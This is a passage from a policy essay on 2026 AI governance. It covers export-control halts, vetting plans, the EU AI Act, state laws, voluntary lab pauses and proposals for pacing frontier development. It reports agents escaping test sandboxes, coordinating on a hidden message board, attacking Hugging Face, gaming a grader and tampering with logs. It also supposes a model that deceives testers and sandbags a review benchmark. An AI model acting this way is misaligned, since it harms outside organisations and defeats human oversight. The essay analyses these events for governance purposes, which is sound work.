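On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", citing "significant progress" in dealing with the risks, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also flagged more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious ways around its filters, and staff and compute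 for joint research. The White House had asked for voluntary early access ten days before the letter, so the order may have considerably strengthened the government's bargaining position.

### Doubts about the legal basis

The Commerce Department can publish rules for all exporters, or it can notify a single company in a confidential letter that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. In its letter to Anthropic, the department cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

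The second power fits the order badly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the power applies to a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country.

It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The pending bill on remote access suggests that legislators thought the department lacked the power to regulate it.

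The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. If a foreign developer can acquire a model's abilities from its answers, selling access begins to look like exporting the model. But Harvard Law Review makes a comparison with ordinary software that complicates this argument. An engineer can, with effort, reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

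No court has ruled on this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department took a similarly broad view of remote access in its November rule on overseas data centres, so a ruling against the department could weaken the chip controls too.

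### What an order of this kind can reach

If the Commerce Department sent the same letter to Corvane, the version that customers were already using might be offline by the next morning. Few other forms of coordination can work that quickly, and speed matters a great deal when a dangerous system is already running.

The successor's training could continue. Corvane's foreign staff would have to stop working with the model, which might slow the project badly if they were a large share of its researchers, but the American staff could carry on and keep using the finished model inside the company. An export order would do little to restrict a system that helps to build its own successors at this stage, when it would be most dangerous.

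The letter would not bind Corvane's rivals either. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, according to Anthropic, it could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. The department could have written to OpenAI too, but it would have needed a separate letter for each company, and each company could have gone to court.

The process also worries people who want governments to have the power to stop a model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) supports a power to block unsafe releases, as long as the law sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The company argued that the June order met none of these conditions, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but its complaint about process is hard to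 dismiss because the letter was confidential and officials described their evidence to the company only verbally.

Letting officials halt a model without publishing their reasons also creates a political risk, because companies and the public cannot easily tell a safety decision from a punishment. Before the dispute over Fable 5, the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. If people suspect that a halt is a punishment, they may discount the next one even if the danger is real.

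### The White House vetting plan

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order that explicitly avoided compulsory licences. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes a voluntary scheme in which developers give federal agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Officials would also help choose which organisations get a model first. A draft that Trump abandoned in May had set the period at 90 days, and an earlier draft would reportedly have made the review mandatory.

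The final order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance of new models. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, this exclusion applies to developing models as well as distributing them. An agency that found something alarming in those 30 days could ask the developer to wait, but would need another law to force it to.

Requests can have an effect, though. Mayer Brown reported that on 26 June another developer announced it would first release its new models to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. Anthropic's models were still under restriction at the time, and a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product overnight has a good reason to agree.

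The administration finished the detailed framework by early August and went through it with companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. More than a month later the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, but secrecy is harder to justify for the rest of the framework, because outsiders cannot tell what happens after a bad result.

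A model's score on a classified benchmark of hacking ability determines whether it qualifies for review. Corvane's model could escape review by deliberately doing badly on the benchmark, unless the testers could spot the deception.

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan also exempts lower-cost open models. The exemption is strange, at least with regard to takeover risk, because only a review before release could prevent an open-weight model from spreading. The case for the exemption is that most cheap models are well behind the frontier and that reviewing all of them would take a lot of testers' time.

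The Associated Press reported that by November the testing body, now called CAISSI, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. This contact might give its findings more weight, but it might also allow the president's staff to suppress a warning. Several developers agreed under a separate White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, but these audits also depend on the developers' consent.

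### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The European Union has a clearer power to take a model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The risks it lists include problems in controlling a model and models that copy themselves, so the law covers dangers that could lead to a takeover.

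The Commission can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, appoint independent experts to help and ask for access to source code. A panel of scientists can also alert it to a danger. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The act calls such a demand a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Corvane had a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A fine of 3% is large, but a developer in a close race might accept it if it decided that losing its European customers for several months would cost more.

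These powers apply only once a developer places its model on the European market. The act exempts research, testing and development before then. In most circumstances, the Commission therefore cannot act against a model that Corvane never offers in Europe, including one it keeps for its own use in California. If the Commission did order a model off the European market, the developer could still run it everywhere else.

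The act may still give Europe an early warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which can be before training ends. If the model is intended for the European market, officials could question the developer while there was still time to change it. But the notice would show only that the model was large. If the model had deceived its testers, officials would find out only from the developer or an evaluation.

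By early December the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. That is little time to evaluate a model, hear from its developer and order a withdrawal, so it is too early to judge how readily the Commission would use its strongest measure.

### American state laws

California and New York have passed frontier-model laws that require disclosure but do not let officials order a halt. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

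SB 53 would do more for Corvane's engineer than the European law. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Corvane was testing for hacking and had not set out to provoke deception, so it might well have to report what the engineer found. Its lawyers could argue that failing a test does not raise the risk of catastrophe. Even if they lost that argument, Corvane could file its report and keep training.

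New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both states had considered going further. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models fully and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar bar on release, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Governors were evidently much more willing to accept disclosure requirements than rules that could keep a product off the market.

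### Whether federal law should override the states

Many developers and members of the Trump administration want a single federal standard to replace state AI laws. They argue that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model, and that the burden would help China. Opponents answer that Congress has repeatedly failed to pass a law, so overriding the state rules could leave nothing in their place.

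The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used the order to request a proposal for federal legislation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress to override these laws or a court to block them.

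For takeover risk, what a law contains matters more than whether a state or the federal government passes it. A federal law that only overrode the California and New York laws would end the duty to report a model like Corvane's, leaving federal officials with export law and whatever the company chose to tell them. It would not take away any official's power to halt a model, because the state laws grant none. A federal law could instead keep the reporting duties and let officials stop training or internal use anywhere in the country, so that a careful American company would at least not have to stop while its American rivals carried on.

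## The 2026 incidents and the pauses that followed

OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work several times in the second half of 2026 without any government ordering them to. The pauses came in the months after the companies' own AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These events are the best test so far of Ngo's suggestion that misbehaviour by weaker systems would make coordination easier, provided that it came to light and developers did more than patch the symptom.

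### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well agents running on several of its models could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but many got out of their test environment and communicated through an improvised message board. From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the trouble came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

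The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title as the investigators' report, wrote that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on any task, then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it. This effort was wasted because OpenAI's version of the software did not run the check they were trying to pass.

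Although this was not an attempted takeover, agents with separate tasks divided up work that nobody had assigned, and some neglected their own tasks to collect passwords and gain access that might be useful to the group. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

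OpenAI points out that the tests lacked safeguards included in its customers' versions. When it later added ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about OpenAI's own laboratories, where new models run long before release.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing company made a similar error, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says that every major AI lab had reported cyber incidents by 19 August, which would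 include Google.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had understood what its staff had already seen. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know about the board or realise what the agents' messages meant. Security staff fixed a known vulnerability and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

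OpenAI had therefore fixed the immediate problem without addressing its cause and carried on, though apparently because of poor communication and not to hide anything. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several other signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI later concluded that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not used such monitoring on these tests.

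Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had also reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the same day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters, and OpenAI began stopping the tests. On 20 July it found that its agents were behind the Hugging Face attack, and it disclosed this the next day.

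OpenAI took its first steps to stop the tests eight days after the break-in began. If the agents had attacked a company with weaker security, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have noticed in that time.

### What outsiders could investigate

OpenAI let outsiders examine the incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research worked at its offices for a total of six days. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report said so. But OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the week in which agents worked their way into its own research cluster.

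A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, required by law if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

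METR has also called for independent investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A developer could resume training well before it finished, unless someone had the power to make the developer wait.

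### OpenAI's August slowdown

Immediately after discovering the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then let each kind of work resume once it judged that work safe. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, but only on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, but smaller training runs and tests continued, as did sales of existing models.

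OpenAI was reacting both to the attack and to GPT-6 Astra's possible Critical rating for hacking, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had disclosed on 7 August. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That is hard to reconcile with its announcement of the pause, which named the attack first.

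Fortune describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI had previously paused internal use of a model that posted results publicly after OpenAI told it to share them only on an internal messaging service.

No outside body is known to have confirmed what OpenAI stopped in August. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI would not tell the Guardian when the slowdown had begun or when it would end, according to The Insider's Russian summary of the Guardian's report, *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ* (2026). Rivals could not have matched the pause without knowing those dates.

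### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's broadest pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped that model's training run and soon halted training and internal tool use for all its most capable models. Customers could still use the models already on sale. The Associated Press at first linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

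OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They sometimes succeeded, by finding previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

But OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. For 22 days, outsiders had good reason to think the company was still paused. A competitor that had stopped in response to the September announcement would have been pausing alone for those three weeks. The delay was a small example of the verification problem, and it did not require anyone to lie.

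The repairs were also hard to check. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. They had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents, so Hugging Face was one of many affected.

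On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what OpenAI had authorised it to do.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is probably the most encouraging of the year for anyone worried about takeover, because it was a response to the model's own behaviour and not just to what criminals might do with it. But a company can still use a model it doesn't release, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper.

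### Anthropic's summer pause and winter delay

Anthropic, by contrast, said publicly on 14 August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its models' break-ins during tests probably prompted these steps. Both statements can be true, since training on other tasks could continue, but anyone who had read only the first would have thought that Anthropic was not pausing anything.

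On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. The company wanted to raise its security and alignment standards before it started. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

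This kind of delay addresses danger earlier than any of OpenAI's pauses did, because the model does not exist yet. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved, so some of the extra time should go into making the next model safer. The company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which suggests how much work remained after three years of safety policies.

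Smaller research projects continue, however, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. The company will make that judgment itself. (It published the decision alongside proposals for federal law.)

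The table sets each pause beside models that competitors released or announced at about the same time.

| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Outside check | Competitors' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Smaller training runs, tests, sales | Two weeks; largest run on hold until 28 August | None published | Meta's Muse Glimmer, xAI's Grok 4.6 |
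| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking evaluations, riskier training environments | Other training, sales | Several weeks | None published | Probably the same two |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal tool use of the most capable models | Sales | 11 days | METR and Redwood had not verified repairs | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Public release planned for October | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | Open-ended | None published | Gemini 4 Argon |
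| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of the next frontier model | Smaller research projects, sales | At least six weeks | None published | Too early to say |

No company stopped selling its existing models in any of these cases, so the pauses would have done little about a dangerous system that customers were already using, which is the harder of Corvane's two problems. The pauses did affect the successor Corvane was training, and the companies showed that they can stop much of their work within days when they want to.

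### Whether stopping alone was costly

OpenAI is the main source for the claim that the pause was costly. In August it wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify either. The closest it came was an estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring would continue to use that computing power even if OpenAI never paused again.

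There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers because of the August pause. It released Astra on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). By 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of Astra was straining its supply of chips (Siddiqui, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, 2026).

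Astra initially trailed some rivals on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2026). It scored five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released two days earlier, and also scored below Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3. An earlier release would have given OpenAI some time before those models arrived, but it would not have raised Astra's score. Artificial Analysis revised the index the following week, and Astra and Fable 5.1 then tied for first place. By this measure, any ground OpenAI lost was too small to distinguish from the effect of revising the index.

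A pause can also help a company keep its staff. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without one. OpenAI had recently lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems. Corvane feared that staff would leave if it stopped, but continuing may also drive away some of the people a developer most needs.

Safety concerns are a more convincing explanation for the pauses than the commercial motives some observers suspect, although those motives may have made the decision easier. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists the cynical explanations: the companies wanted to keep out competitors, cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or cope with a shortage of chips. The chip shortage was real, at least by September. But OpenAI had a documented break-in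 to respond to, and admitting that its models were misaligned was unlikely to impress investors.

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because six weeks is a long time in this industry. Amodei noted that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its nearest American competitor, the delay would use up almost half of it. The same delay would use up about 15% of a nine-month lead over a Chinese developer. By these estimates, a six-week delay would weaken Anthropic's position mainly against other American companies.

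The stock market provides no evidence yet on the cost of the delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay.

The evidence from 2026 covers only short pauses. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, and the companies chose the timing and length themselves, so they probably picked stops their businesses could withstand. A serious alignment problem might require a halt of a year, which could still ruin a developer whose rivals carried on. The 2026 pauses undermine the excuse that a company cannot stop for a few weeks, but they are weak evidence about whether it could survive a long enough stop.

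### From separate pauses to a joint one

Ngo worried in 2020 that companies would discount the danger because it was speculative. Discounting it became much harder after July. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and acknowledged that its models were now capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. One of the three investigators called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Agents in this attack had tried to tamper with logs, and more capable ones may succeed.

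In August, Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in a letter to stop AI development, and members of Congress pushed harder to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Sanders could not compel the companies to stop, and the pause that OpenAI announced a week later was much narrower than the one he wanted.

The companies paused at different times after the incidents. OpenAI paused on 20 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later. By the time Anthropic postponed its pre-training in November, OpenAI had been training again for weeks. Altman told his staff in September that he was open to coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs, but Siddiqui reported that getting competitors to agree might be difficult.

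## The attempt to agree shared limits on AI development

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone when to pause, what to stop and when to resume, so neither could count on the other. Some of their employees had already proposed common rules that could slow every frontier developer at once, and their chief executives later did the same. These proposals came between July and November 2026.

### The employees' letter

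On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei signed it. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the total passed 1,200 a day later.

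The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the request and took the letter as proof that many employees expect automated research to speed up soon and are terrified of what might follow.

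A chief executive could sign this without giving up any customers or training time, which probably helps explain the support. It was still a sensible request, because much of the technology for verifying a joint halt does not exist yet.

That month, Altman also told a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This argument is about giving defenders time to prepare for hackers, and it would apply even if every model did exactly what its users wanted.

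### Amodei's September essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if it had been more capable and no better aligned. He worried that within 6–12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

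That forecast is Amodei's own judgment, and he did not show how he reached it. His argument about what to do with extra time is stronger. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

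Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access similar to its staff's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

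An embedded evaluator could have read the working notes of Corvane's model as well as its scores. She might also have been able to assure rivals that Corvane had stopped training the model's successor.

The other chief executives mostly agreed with Amodei, at least in public. Musk posted that he was right, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing". Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic and implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down. Altman gave the longest reply, according to the Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure could justify recklessness. He also wrote that OpenAI now prepares a safety case (a written argument that the work is safe enough) before any reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable.

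Altman's safety cases address a weakness in the older company frameworks, which he admitted had focused on releasing finished models. Both men stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Pacing was easy to agree on partly because nobody had yet put a number on it. In early November ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models since calling for a slower pace.

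### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four layers of control:

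- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team to make sure that those controls work.
- An independent auditor or evaluator to assess them from outside.
- An independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Including alignment and training improves on the White House vetting plan, which selects models by their hacking ability and examines them shortly before release. The signatories also promised to stop their models from hacking systems in unintended ways, an obvious response to the summer's incidents.

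However, the accord neither limits how fast a company may go nor specifies conditions under which it must stop. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that it also has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no common auditor or testing method, so two auditors could apply quite different standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

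If Corvane had signed, its auditor might well have discovered the deception and told the board committee. The accord does not require anyone to tell the government or Corvane's rivals. This may be why Zuckerberg, who had been unenthusiastic about a slowdown, could praise it as a significant step. Several important companies did not sign. Nadella and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, were at the meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

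### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

Two months later Amodei turned from voluntary promises to legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, offers an "early outline" of a law for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, describes its five principles in detail:

1. Developers must assess a model's risks when they start to train it and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They must also publish serious incidents.
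2. A government agency, or testers it approves, must test and audit models. If a model poses an unacceptable risk to society, officials may block its release, its training or its use inside the company.
3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A markedly more capable model may not help to improve the next generation for about 60 to 90 days, and the agency may extend the wait.
5. A model that reaches a given level of ability must meet safety and security standards to match. If it does not, officials may block its training or deployment.

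The powers to block training and internal use would make the biggest difference to takeover risk. No American official clearly has them now, and the European Commission cannot normally act until a developer offers its model in Europe. Under Amodei's law, an official who heard about Corvane's deception could stop the successor halfway through training and bar Corvane's own researchers from using the current version. Corvane's American rivals would face the same rules, so they could not lawfully use a similarly dangerous model to overtake it.

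It is less clear how officials would decide which risks are unacceptable. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also doubts that the risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Someone would therefore need to review the assessments rigorously and have the power to reject them. Embedded evaluators could do some of the reviewing, but the agency would still have to make the final decision.

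### What a 90-day wait would do

The waiting period is the most original part of the proposal. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by giving people time to study each new model before it helps build another. The waiting period would cause less delay for developers who can work well without the new model.

Suppose Corvane needs 120 days to build each generation with help from its latest model, and works at 75% of that speed with the previous model. During a 90-day wait, it would use the previous model and complete 67.5 days' worth of work, then do the remaining 52.5 days' worth at full speed. The cycle would take 142.5 days, 22.5 days longer than without the wait.

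More generally, a wait of *w* days adds *w*(1 − *r*) days to the cycle, where *r* is the speed with the older model divided by the speed with the new one. The delay is smaller if the older model can finish the job before the wait ends. The table gives the days added to Corvane's 120-day cycle.

| Length of wait | Older model gives 75% of the speed | Older model gives 50% of the speed | No progress without the new model |
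|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3.5 | 7 | 14 |
| 60 days | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 90 days | 22.5 | 45 | 90 |

The middle column is probably close to an upper limit for Anthropic at present. In November METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. If so, working without AI would roughly halve Anthropic's speed, and working with last season's model should slow it less.

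The wait would have a much larger effect if self-improvement became rapid. If a new model could build its successor in 30 days and its predecessor worked a fifth as fast, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle from 30 days to 102. This is an attractive feature of the rule, because it burdens developers fairly little while models improve gradually and slows them most when each generation is a big leap over the last.

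A wait of sixty to ninety days is also about the right length for examining a model properly, since METR estimates that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. If investigators found something like Corvane's deception on day 80 of a 90-day wait, the agency would need to extend the wait and would have ten days to decide.

The rule would be hard to define, though. A developer could skip the wait by releasing a series of small upgrades, each too small to count as a marked improvement. It could also describe its work as safety research. Anthropic is testing a voluntary wait of 14 days, during which it still uses models for safety and security research if it considers them safe. That exception makes sense because this research is the main purpose of the delay, but a technique for making a model easier to supervise may also make it more capable. Someone would have to read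 the logs to see what the model was doing.

Reuters saw commercial pressure in the difference between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone. Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait. In the example above, a 14-day wait would delay Corvane by between half a week and a week, so Anthropic's wait does more to show that waiting is workable than to slow the company down.

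### OpenAI's limits on how capable AI becomes

OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman suggest two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first is to limit "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with limits that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

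The two companies want to limit different things, though a law could include both limits. Amodei's waiting period would let a developer reach any level of ability as long as it kept stopping along the way. OpenAI's thresholds would let a developer go as fast as it liked until it reached a threshold, where it would have to stop until it met the conditions for passing.

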